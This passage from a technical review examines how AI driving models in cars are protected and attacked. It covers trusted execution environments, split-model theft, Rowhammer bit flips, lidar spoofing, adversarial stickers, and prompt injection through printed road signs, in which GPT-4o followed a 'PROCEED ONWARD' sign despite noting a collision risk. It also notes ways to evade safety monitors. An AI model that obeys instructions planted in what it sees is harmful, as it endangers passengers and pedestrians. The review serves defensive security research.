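*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size of the protected memory at 10 to 32 megabytes. Seven billion 4-bit weights take up 3.5 gigabytes, over 100 times as much. A manufacturer could reserve more memory, but it normally does so when the chip starts, and Linux then can't use that memory. Borrowing memory from Linux later is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each an unbroken stretch. Linux scatters its data, so it has to clear a long stretch first.

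Keeping the protected side small also helps security, because code in the secure state can read all of the normal memory, so a flaw there exposes the whole device. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) attributes the protected side's small memory and lack of GPU access to manufacturers' efforts to limit this danger.

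Most programs that need the accelerator run under Linux, so manufacturers assign it to the normal state. The software driver that controls the accelerator also depends on Linux. For the NPU in one common Rockchip processor, the driver and the parts of Linux it needs total more than 60,000 lines of code. Moving this code to the secure side would add many new flaws, so a model in the TEE usually has to run on the general-purpose cores.

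Researchers have tried four ways round these limits:

| Design | Where the weights are | What does the arithmetic | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | Protected memory | General-purpose cores | Speed and space |
| Split model | Some in protected memory, most outside | Cores for the protected part, accelerator for the rest | The exposed part may give away the hidden one |
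| TEE that takes over the accelerator | Protected memory | Accelerator | Handing the accelerator over quickly and safely |
| Confidential computing | Protected memory that can grow page by page | Cores, or a GPU with its own protection | Finding a car chip that has it |

### The whole model in the TEE

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a whole network can run up to 50 times slower inside a TEE. With a 50-fold slowdown, XPeng's model would produce one trajectory about every four seconds, and the car would travel 116 metres between trajectories.

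*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attempt to close the gap on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia board for robots and similar machines. The main test model was DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its task was to sort 32-by-32-pixel images from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes.

They first reduced the arithmetic. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs has a table $W$ of $nm$ weights and needs as many multiplications for each patch. Wilson and colleagues trained two thin tables to stand in for it, $A$ with $n$ rows and $h$ columns, and $B$ with $h$ rows and $m$ columns:

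$$W \approx AB, \qquad nm \;\rightarrow\; h(n+m)$$

If $n$ and $m$ are both 1,000 and $h$ is 250, the number of multiplications falls from a million to 500,000. A smaller $h$ reduces the number further but also lowers accuracy more. To find out which layers were most sensitive, they added random noise to one layer at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They then gave the sensitive layers a larger $h$. At one setting this kept accuracy at 96.40 percent, compared with 93.55 percent when every layer had the same $h$. They also rounded most of the new weights to 4 bits. Finally, they vectorised the code, which means using processor instructions that multiply four numbers at once.

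| Version | Time per inference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, in the TEE | 4.43 s | 97.29% |
| Vectorised only | 1.80 s | 97.29% |
| Compressed only | 1.77 s | 96.48% |
| Compressed and vectorised | 1.08 s | 96.48% |
| Unmodified, on the GPU without protection | 1.02 s | 97.29% |

The compressed model took up 3.5 megabytes instead of 83 and used at most 22 megabytes of protected memory, so it fits in the space TrustZone normally provides. Accuracy fell more on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes and larger images, where it dropped from 79.72 to 76.44 percent even with milder compression.

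A car at 100 km/h would travel 28 metres in the 1.02 seconds the GPU takes, so matching the GPU does not show that a model can react in time. That GPU time also looks much too slow for the hardware. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) ran ResNet-50, an image network of roughly the same size, on a Jetson Orin Nano, and its figures imply about 320 inferences a second without protection. The network and the board differ, and WarpGuard's network ran on code from TensorRT, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 300. TEE-X does show that compression and vectorising can make a model in TrustZone four times faster, though a well-tuned accelerator would still be much faster.

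### Why split models leak

A split model keeps a small part in the TEE and runs most of the computation on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested one design from each of five families. The first protected only the last layer, the second the first four layers, the third the largest 1 percent of the weights, and the fourth a random 20 percent of the layers. The fifth protected the simple steps between the large multiplications and disguised the weights left outside the TEE by transforming and rearranging them.

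All five designs assume that the exposed weights are of little use without the hidden ones. The designers had overlooked the public models that companies often start from, and Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker access to these. The attacker copied the exposed weights, filled the gaps with weights from a public model, and trained the result on the victim model's outputs for a set of inputs less than 1 percent the size of the training set.

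For comparison, they also built copies from the victim's answers alone, as an attacker would have to do if the whole model were in the TEE. Copies of the split models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as these, and copies of unprotected models were 4.24 times as accurate. The splits therefore left the attacker with about nine-tenths of the accuracy available from an unprotected model. Choosing a better split did not solve the problem, because the right one differed between models and datasets, and a maker could find it only by laborious trial and error.

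Earlier splits leave private information outside the TEE because a company normally trains the whole model on its private data before splitting it, which spreads that information through all the layers. Zhang and colleagues' fix, TEESlice, reverses the order. The company takes a public model as a backbone, leaves it unchanged outside the TEE, and trains only small additional slices on its private data. An algorithm then prunes the slices until they are small enough to run in the TEE, without loss of accuracy. In their tests, TEESlice resisted theft as well as a fully protected model did, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier splits.

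More recent attacks and defenses involve language models. *Game of Arrows* (2025) identifies a weakness common to the lightweight methods that split language models use to disguise their exposed weights. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a newer split that resists theft as well as a fully protected model does, with between a third and a half of the delay of earlier splits.

TEESlice might suit a carmaker that adapts a public model, but one that trained its whole driving network itself has no public part to leave outside the TEE. Splitting a model between the TEE and the GPU also protects mainly against theft. An intruder who controls Linux can still change the exposed layers, and the car will act on the altered results unless the TEE checks the GPU's output.

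### Giving the TEE the accelerator

It would be better to keep all the weights in protected memory and let the TEE use the accelerator. The simplest way is to install one complete driver inside the TEE and another outside it, then switch between them. Each switch takes 32 milliseconds on a Rockchip board, nearly the whole time between two camera frames, because the incoming driver has to set up the board's NPU again.

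TZ-LLM avoids the delay by splitting the NPU driver's work between Linux and the TEE. Linux continues to manage the NPU's power and job queue. When a protected job reaches the front of the queue, Linux hands over to a driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE. This driver first blocks Linux from sending commands to the NPU, then waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to protected memory. If it granted access earlier, a job that Linux had already started could read the weights. After the protected job, the driver reverses these changes. It also numbers the jobs so that a compromised Linux can't repeat or reorder them.

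The system borrows memory from Linux as needed and decrypts later layers while the NPU processes earlier ones. Compared with a similar system without protection, the TEE increased the wait for a language model's first word or word fragment by an average of 5.2 to 28.3 percent, depending on the model and task. After that, the model produced text 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. The second range is probably the better guide for driving, since a driving model would stay in memory for the whole trip. For the same reason, borrowing the memory would save nothing.

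ASGARD, tested on a chip from the same family, uses a hypervisor instead of TrustZone's protected memory. A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and can divide a computer into separate virtual machines. The model runs in a virtual machine that Linux cannot read, and the hypervisor connects the NPU directly to that machine. The hypervisor resets the NPU before reassigning it, to clear any leftover data. The model can then use the manufacturer's unmodified driver.

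Protection made inference 2 percent slower for MobileNetV1, a small image network, but the protected network still ran 4.3 times faster than it did under a split design that disguised its weights. Some networks slowed down more because they contain steps the NPU can't perform, each of which can require an extra pass through Linux. These passes added 34 percent to the inference time of one small language network. Moon and colleagues reordered the steps to group the passes together, which cut the added time to 3 percent for that network and at most 6 percent for the six they tested.

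These overheads are small enough for driving, but neither system protects against everyone who might attack a car. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, and ASGARD's version protects only against software attacks, so an owner with physical access to the board could still try to read the weights as they pass between the memory and the chip. In both designs, an intruder who has taken over Linux can also stop the model without reading it. TZ-LLM doesn't aim to prevent such attacks, and Moon and colleagues note that Linux could withhold the NPU's completion signals. In a car, this could stop a driving model from producing trajectories.

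Average overheads can also hide the occasional slow frame. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Nvidia) studied how much the delay varies when the CPU, the general-purpose processor, has to start the GPU's work for every camera frame. In a pipeline from a camera to a display, the variation was 4.83 milliseconds. It fell to 0.66 milliseconds when the GPU handled successive frames without waiting for the CPU. A car at 100 km/h travels only 13 centimetres in 4.83 milliseconds. But a TEE that takes over the accelerator for each frame requires the CPU to act every time, and adds a change of state to its work.

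Other programs on the same chip can also delay the driving model. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, can be divided in hardware so that each program has its own share of the computing units and memory. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) point out in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* that the Jetson Orin lacks this feature. Its software alternative reserves computing units for a program but leaves the memory shared. A voice assistant could therefore still slow the driving model by using the memory heavily, whether or not a TEE protected the weights.

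### What newer chips offer

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a whole virtual machine, even from the hypervisor, the software that manages it. Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), adds a third kind of protected space, called a realm, to the two that TrustZone provides. The hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to a realm but cannot read its contents. The hardware checks memory page by page, so a realm can grow without needing one continuous block of memory. Realms and TrustZone's secure side cannot read each other's memory, so a flaw in one need not expose the other. CCA also encrypts a realm's memory, which would help against an owner who probes the board. A realm can produce attestation, signed evidence of the software it started with, which a maker could demand before sending the model.

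Abdollahi and colleagues measured an overhead of at most 22 percent for eight models running in a realm. They counted instructions in a simulator because no chip with CCA existed when they wrote in 2025. The simulator does not reproduce the timing of real memory, so the figure is only a rough guide to speed. They also assumed that the hypervisor would give the realm enough processor time, which CCA does not guarantee.

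Nvidia builds confidential computing into some of its data-centre GPUs, but its smaller chips may not have it. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, wrote in 2026 that GPU TEEs need hardware that the Jetson Orin lacks. The Jetson Thor has a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation, and Blackwell data-centre GPUs support confidential computing. However, an unnamed respondent in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* wrote that the feature seemed to be unsupported on the Thor and available only on separate GPUs.

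This is weak evidence about cars. Jetson is Nvidia's line for robots, and neither statement covers DRIVE, the chips it sells to carmakers. The two lines are closely related, so the DRIVE versions are unlikely to protect GPU memory in this way. A carmaker should not assume that a protection advertised for the Blackwell generation comes with its Thor.

### Changing a weight without permission

Research on protecting models in devices has concentrated on theft. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defences dealt with stolen intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attacks did. But an attacker may also be able to alter a driving model without write access to its memory.

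Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row, it slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes all the charges many times a second, but a program that opens the same rows often enough between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, which is called Rowhammer. Limits on where a program may write don't prevent this, because the program only reads its own data.

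Researchers had studied Rowhammer mostly on ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first showed it on a separate GPU in *GPUHammer*, using an Nvidia A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked. In five common image networks, a single flip could reduce accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

One bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store 16-bit weights. Apart from its sign, a weight consists of an exponent $e$ of five bits and a fraction $f$ of ten:

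$$w = \pm\, 2^{\,e-15}\left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

The top bit of the exponent is 0 in every weight smaller than 2. Flipping it adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.1234 becomes about 8,087 and dominates its sum.

The 8-bit numbers that carmakers favour limit this damage. The same weight is stored as 31, and flipping its top bit gives −97, which stands for about −0.38 instead of 0.12. The wrong value is no larger than other weights in the layer. The scale factors remain a weak point because software often stores them as 16- or 32-bit numbers with exponents, and one flip in a scale factor would change every weight that depends on it. An attacker might also be able to flip several bits. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used flipped bits to plant backdoors.

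None of this was tested in a car. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's data into a vulnerable place in memory, and the card's error correction was off. In a car, the attacker's program might be a compromised voice assistant that shares a chip with the driving model. Nvidia's Orin and Thor use LPDDR, a low-power memory shared by the processor and GPU, instead of GDDR6. LPDDR is not immune, since Lin and colleagues mention an earlier attack that flipped bits in it through the GPU of an Arm chip. They also cite measurements in which bits began to flip after a row was opened 139,000 times in older DDR3 memory, but only 4,800 times in LPDDR4. It remains unknown whether an attacker could do the same on a current driving computer, which has its own refresh rate and countermeasures.

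Nvidia confirmed the problem on the A6000. Lin and a larger team later wrote *GPUBreach*, a 2026 conference paper cited by Wilson and colleagues. It uses Rowhammer on GPUs to gain rights that the attacker's program should not have, which is called privilege escalation. This could be worse than a damaged weight, because an intruder with enough rights can read or replace the whole model.

### Catching a changed weight

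Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each group of data bits. For 64 data bits, the pattern of $r$ check bits has to distinguish an error in any of the $64 + r$ positions from no error at all:

$$2^r \geq 64 + r + 1$$

The smallest $r$ that satisfies this is 7. With an eighth bit, the memory can also detect and report two errors, but not repair them. This takes one extra bit for every eight bits of data, or 12.5 percent more storage. Lin and colleagues note that turning on error correction can slow a GPU with GDDR memory and reduce its usable capacity, and that cloud customers can turn it off. The eight bit flips they found were all in different rows, so single-error correction would probably have repaired every one. They left attacks on memory with error correction for later work.

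A carmaker can also check the weights in software. A trusted program periodically hashes the weights in memory and compares the result with the value the carmaker signed. TrustZone is well suited to this because code in the secure state can read normal memory, and the check needs little secure memory. The hash should be cryptographic. A simple sum would catch most random errors, but an attacker could choose changes that cancel out.

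Checking the model's weights mainly uses memory bandwidth. Reading seven billion 4-bit weights takes 13 milliseconds, so checking them before every camera frame would use about 39 percent of a Thor's memory bandwidth and leave too little for the driving model. One check a second would use 1.3 percent, plus the processor time for the hash. At 100 km/h, the car could then travel up to 28 metres on a damaged model before the next check began, and deciding how it should respond to a failed check at that speed is a separate, difficult problem.

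An accelerator that checks each block of weights as it reads it would remove the gap. The chip stores a short code with each block, calculated from the data and a secret key, and recalculates the code on reading. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this adds memory traffic because the chip has to fetch the codes as well as the data. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of weights adds 12.5 percent to the traffic, and one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6 percent. A code also cannot show whether a block is current, since an attacker could put back an old block together with its old code. Designers prevent this with further layers of codes. The top layer stays on the chip, but fetching the others adds more traffic.

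Neural networks make this protection easier because the data each layer needs is known in advance. Xuan and colleagues used this to choose block sizes and to combine the checks for whole layers. In simulation, their design ran about 12 percent faster than earlier protected accelerators. An earlier prototype, *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), ran on a reprogrammable chip, and its memory encryption slowed inference by about 3 percent. Protection of this kind could meet a driving deadline, but a carmaker cannot add it to a chip it has already bought.

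### Checking the program as it runs

A model with the right weights can still give wrong outputs if the program that uses them doesn't run as intended. Ordinary attestation shows which software a device loaded, but not how that software ran afterwards. An attacker who finds a memory error in the GPU's code can make it jump to the wrong instructions without changing any file on the device. Run-time attestation records the path a program takes through its code and compares it with the permitted paths.

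WarpGuard does this for the CPU and GPU together. It also checks that each place in the CPU's program starts the GPU code that belongs there. Without this check, an attacker could swap one approved program for another. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a genuine model for another task. Every signature would still be valid, but the model would report no obstacle for most inputs.

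A GPU runs thousands of threads, or parallel copies of a calculation, and recording each one would produce far too much data. WarpGuard instead makes one record for each group of 32 threads, because the threads in a group normally take the same steps. In a test on the Jetson Orin Nano, it detected a hijacked GPU program. The prototype did not yet check automatically which GPU program the CPU had started, so a person had to read that part of the log.

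The slowdown depends on how much detail is recorded. For eight image networks, recording only the start of each function made inference 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. The same slowdown would reduce XPeng's 12 trajectories a second to between 6.3 and 1.7, and a car at 100 km/h would travel 4 to 16 metres between trajectories. Recording every short run of instructions made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower. In the worst case, an object detector processed one image every 4.5 seconds, during which the car would travel 126 metres.

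Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which may be fair for a slow robot. Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools they used to insert the recording code. Some CPUs have circuits that trace a program's route with less than 5 percent overhead, but Nvidia offers no public equivalent for its GPUs. WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system and drivers are secure, and it does not detect changed data, so a GPU program that follows every permitted step with an altered weight would pass.

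### Encrypted computation and proofs

Homomorphic encryption is one cryptographic way to protect a model without trusting the chip. The computer calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted result, so the weights never appear in readable form. Zhang and colleagues rule this out for mobile devices because it needs too much computing power, and Abdollahi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Even if it were faster, the trajectory would come out encrypted, and in the basic scheme the key that decrypts it also decrypts the weights. A thief could look for the key if it were stored in the car, but if the carmaker kept it, the car would have to wait for a reply by radio before it could steer.

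A proof of inference is data showing that a particular model produced a particular output, and it can do so without revealing the model's weights. The computer can complete the proof only after it finishes the inference, and proving normally takes much longer than the inference itself. The proof would arrive after the car had braked or failed to brake, so it might help an investigator after a crash, but it could not stop the car from acting on a false output.

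## Can a protected model still be fooled by what it sees?

The protections described so far cover a model's weights and the program that runs them, but not the images the camera captures. If an attacker places a printed sign in view, the correct model runs correctly on a deceptive image. The car may then miss a stop sign even though the signature is valid and the hash matches.

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. It can be a sticker on a sign, a laser pulse aimed at a sensor, or a sound that passengers hear as noise but a voice assistant processes as a command. Unlike a backdoor, it works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

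### How much secrecy helps

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and has to learn from the model's behaviour or practise on a substitute.

With the weights, an attacker can calculate how strongly the model's output depends on each number in an image. Call this sensitivity $g_i$ for the $i$-th number. If no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises some numbers and lowers others so that all the effects add up. For small changes, the output then moves by about

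$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction pushes the model's output towards a mistake. If the output were equally sensitive to every number, random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the output only 1/388 as far. A change that a person would hardly notice can therefore mislead a model that copes well with ordinary noise.

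Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested such noise on vision-language models. The noise changed each number by at most 6 percent of its range. With it, the open model Qwen2.5-VL planned the attacker's actions instead of the user's in 94 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for random noise. They also tried the noise on two models they had not calculated it for. No version succeeded in more than 14 percent of cases on InternVL or about 1 percent on GPT-4o.

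Wilson and colleagues report a smaller gap for DeiT-Base, an image classifier. Attacks on it succeeded 99.4 percent of the time when the attacker had the weights and 60 percent when the attacker did not. The two figures come from different attack papers, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap. Classifying images is also much simpler than driving, and a 60 percent success rate would still be far too high for a car. Secrecy helped more against attacks that flip bits in memory, reducing their success rate from 100 percent to zero.

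An attack probably carries over better when the substitute model closely resembles the target. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites surveys that found more than 20 designs for driving systems with vision-language models. This variety makes a good substitute harder to guess, though guessing is easier if the carmaker has adapted a public model. An owner can also test signs on their own car as often as they like, without access to the model's weights.

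### Stop signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. For years afterwards, researchers tested such attacks mainly on academic models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, and used two public models to calculate the sticker patterns. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model and car sign function, driving each one three times.

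Two of the 30 combinations (6.67 percent) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Both were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The car missed the sign on every run but still recognised speed limits. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four.

A combination that failed in all three runs does not show that a car is immune, because an attack that works 30 percent of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is much less likely to explain 28 failures together.

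The researchers found a possible explanation in the way cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To fake a sign, one success is enough. If the attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

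$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding succeeds 3 percent of the time and faking succeeds 97 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the memory. Some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90 percent then had rates of 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the weights.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had memory, and the only car without it was never fooled. Differences between the cars' models must also matter.

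The tests may understate the danger in two ways. First, the cars drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 25 mph they would have about 4.5 seconds, so a sticker would not have to work for as long. Second, on the four cars the researchers tested only hiding, although their analysis suggests that faking is easier.

### Lasers aimed at a lidar

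A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. An attacker can hide an object by sending stronger pulses that drown out the real echoes, or make a false object appear by sending pulses that imitate them. Until recently, researchers had shown this only at short range and at walking pace or slower.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and keeps a laser pointed at it. On a private road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian at 60 km/h and started the attack from about 110 metres. The object detector missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs that distance just to brake, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detected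 a pedestrian there would probably hit them.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and ignore echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also helps against attacks. An older attack removed at most about 20 percent of the points from two such lidars. Sato and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for lidars with fingerprinting, and it removed 96 to 100 percent of the points in a region 20 degrees wide.

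This second attack was weaker on the road. At 60 km/h it always hid the pedestrian beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time at that closer range, so the attack may have had no effect there. A car that detects someone at 40 metres has 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to react before it must brake, so fingerprinting might leave just enough time to stop. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but it would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes.

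A person drove the car in these tests, and the pedestrian stood beside the lane. The researchers also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. The vehicle crashed into an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in another test it stopped from 15 km/h for a wall that wasn't there. The road was straight and flat, and the equipment was expensive. Commercial robotaxis may have defences that outsiders don't know about.

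Lidar also helps many self-driving cars work out where they are. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes laser attacks on ground vehicles that caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three positioning methods tested. According to earlier work cited in its follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road. The attacker in *D-SLAMSpoof* needs to know the car's route and lidar type, but not its software.

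Attackers can also deceive a lidar without using a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can make objects appear or disappear in lidar data, and Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did the same with radio interference in *PhantomLiDAR*. Mirrors need no electronics, so a mirror attack would be much cheaper than one that uses a laser to track a moving car.

### When a sign gives the model an order

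A model that can read may treat any text in view as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker plants the text. A driving model can't avoid this by ignoring signs, because it has to obey many of them.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for words and colours that would make one sign fool the model in many scenes. They assumed an attacker who cannot access the model's weights but can query it and knows the developer's standing instructions. They tested the signs on images with DriveLM, a system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. Then they printed signs for a small robotic vehicle and placed a second robot in its way, so the vehicle should have stopped.

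| Test | Model | Attacker's chosen action without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New driving images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

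GPT-4o reads text better, which is probably why it was easier to deceive. In one robot test, its explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign's "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe. InternVL's results are harder to interpret because it often chose the wrong action with no sign at all. In the driving images, it did so only 18 percentage points more often with the sign. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so people nearby might not understand a sign's instructions to the car.

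A later attack requires even less knowledge. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the attack text in advance, without querying the target system or knowing what its user would ask. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70 to 98 percent of simulated tests, and in over 80 percent of tests on a ground robot with a camera.

None of these experiments used a road car. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still mostly too slow for safety-critical control and tend to play a supporting role in cars. XPeng's driving model is built on one, but it produces a trajectory, whereas DriveLM first states its decision in words. We can therefore infer little from the success rates for DriveLM about how XPeng's model would respond to the same sign.

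End-to-end models that don't read text can instead be fooled by visual patterns. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes a single patch designed to work across many scenes and tests it on recorded driving data. The patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 percent for one planning model, DiffusionDrive. Most of the planned paths remained reasonable in other respects, so a casual check of the output might miss the problem.

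### Comparing sensors and moments

A car can compare its camera with its lidar or radar, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to fake one. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a pedestrian, but faking one requires fooling both. Most designs weigh the sensors in a more complicated way. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how a lidar error can lead to a collision when lidar dominates the result.

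Sato and colleagues regard combining sensors as helpful but far from sufficient. Extra sensors add cost and may open new routes for attack. Researchers have also tested this defence against attackers who expected it. Sato's team cites a 2021 paper, *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, about attacks on systems that combine cameras and LiDAR.

Comparing successive moments requires few extra resources because the car already has the data. The sign memory in production cars is a simple form of this. It makes signs harder to hide, but it can also keep a false sign in memory until the car has passed it. The three sticker attacks were not designed to overcome this memory, so their failure is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker would probably fake signs instead of hiding them.

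The lidar attacks leave a scrambled pattern of points, and a car could slow down when it detects that pattern. Sato and colleagues propose this defense but did not test it, so it is unclear how often a car would slow down when there is no attack.

### Filtering the input

Compressing an image removes some of the fine noise that an attacker adds. This takes little computation, but an attacker can plan for it. Chang and colleagues designed one version of their noise to survive JPEG compression, and its success rate against the known model stayed at 94 percent. More elaborate filters use a second neural network to reconstruct a clean image, but they are often too slow for a car.

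Filters that remove text can also remove a real warning. Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences and found that these made models miss legitimate instructions. In their own defence, one model lists the instructions visible in the scene, another judges whether to follow them, and a third makes the plan. They report that this preserves over 95 percent of helpful instructions and reduces the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent.

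Of the seven models, four followed at least 97 percent of the helpful instructions and two followed about 90 percent, but DeepSeek's followed only 38 percent. The main tests involved editing photographs and handling household objects. The extra steps would also slow a car's decisions. If each step took as long as the original decision, XPeng's 12 trajectories a second would fall to four.

Chang and colleagues add a mathematical guarantee through randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. In the usual version, the noise has a spread $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies gives the same answer. No change smaller than

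$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. But $R$ is small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.99, then $R$ is 0.58. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, so the guarantee would not cover a sticker or a sign. With 100 noisy copies for each decision, XPeng's computer would also need about eight seconds per trajectory.

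### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers generate deceptive inputs and teach the model the right answer for each. This adds no delay in the car, but training takes more computation, roughly eleven times as much if each deceptive image takes ten rounds of calculation. It can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

The training simulates an attacker who knows the weights, but its protection is much less certain against kinds of attack that the engineers left out. For example, a model trained to resist faint noise may still follow a printed instruction. Burbano and colleagues list training against such instructions, along with better filters, among the defences that still need research.

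### A simple monitor beside the model

A run-time safety monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the driving model's plan and can overrule it. One possible rule compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance that the car needs to stop:

$$d_{\min} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. At 60 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 28 metres to stop, so the monitor brakes if the gap is smaller than that.

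Such a monitor needs little computing power, and because it doesn't read text, no sign can prevent it from braking. In the robot test, it would have stopped the vehicle in front of the obstacle. But it has to measure the distance correctly. If it relies on the same lidar as the driving model, a laser that hides a pedestrian from the model also hides them from the monitor. A radar would give it an independent measurement, though an attacker might then create a false obstacle to make the car brake hard in traffic.

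*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies this weakness in automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. There seem to be few published measurements of how monitors perform against an attacker who knows their rules. Such an attacker could also stay within those rules, for example by using a sign that sends the car the wrong way down an empty street.

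## How does a car know that an update is genuine?

A carmaker that discovers its driving model misreads certain signs will want to send its cars a replacement. The simplest protection is for one server to sign each update and for every car to check that signature before installing the file. This stops a stranger from installing their own software, but it doesn't prevent several other attacks.

A thief who copies the signing key can sign anything for every car that trusts it. This is a realistic risk because update servers attract attackers. *Uptane*, by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, lists 17 organisations whose software repositories attackers had compromised by 2016, including Adobe, Microsoft and GitHub.

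An attacker without the signing key can still misuse genuine files. In a rollback attack, they send the car an old software version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, they keep sending the update the car already has, so it never learns of a newer one. In a mix-and-match attack, they get the car to install genuine files that don't work together. The signatures are valid in all three cases, because a signature covers a file's contents but not whether the file is current or which other files belong with it.

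### Two repositories that have to agree

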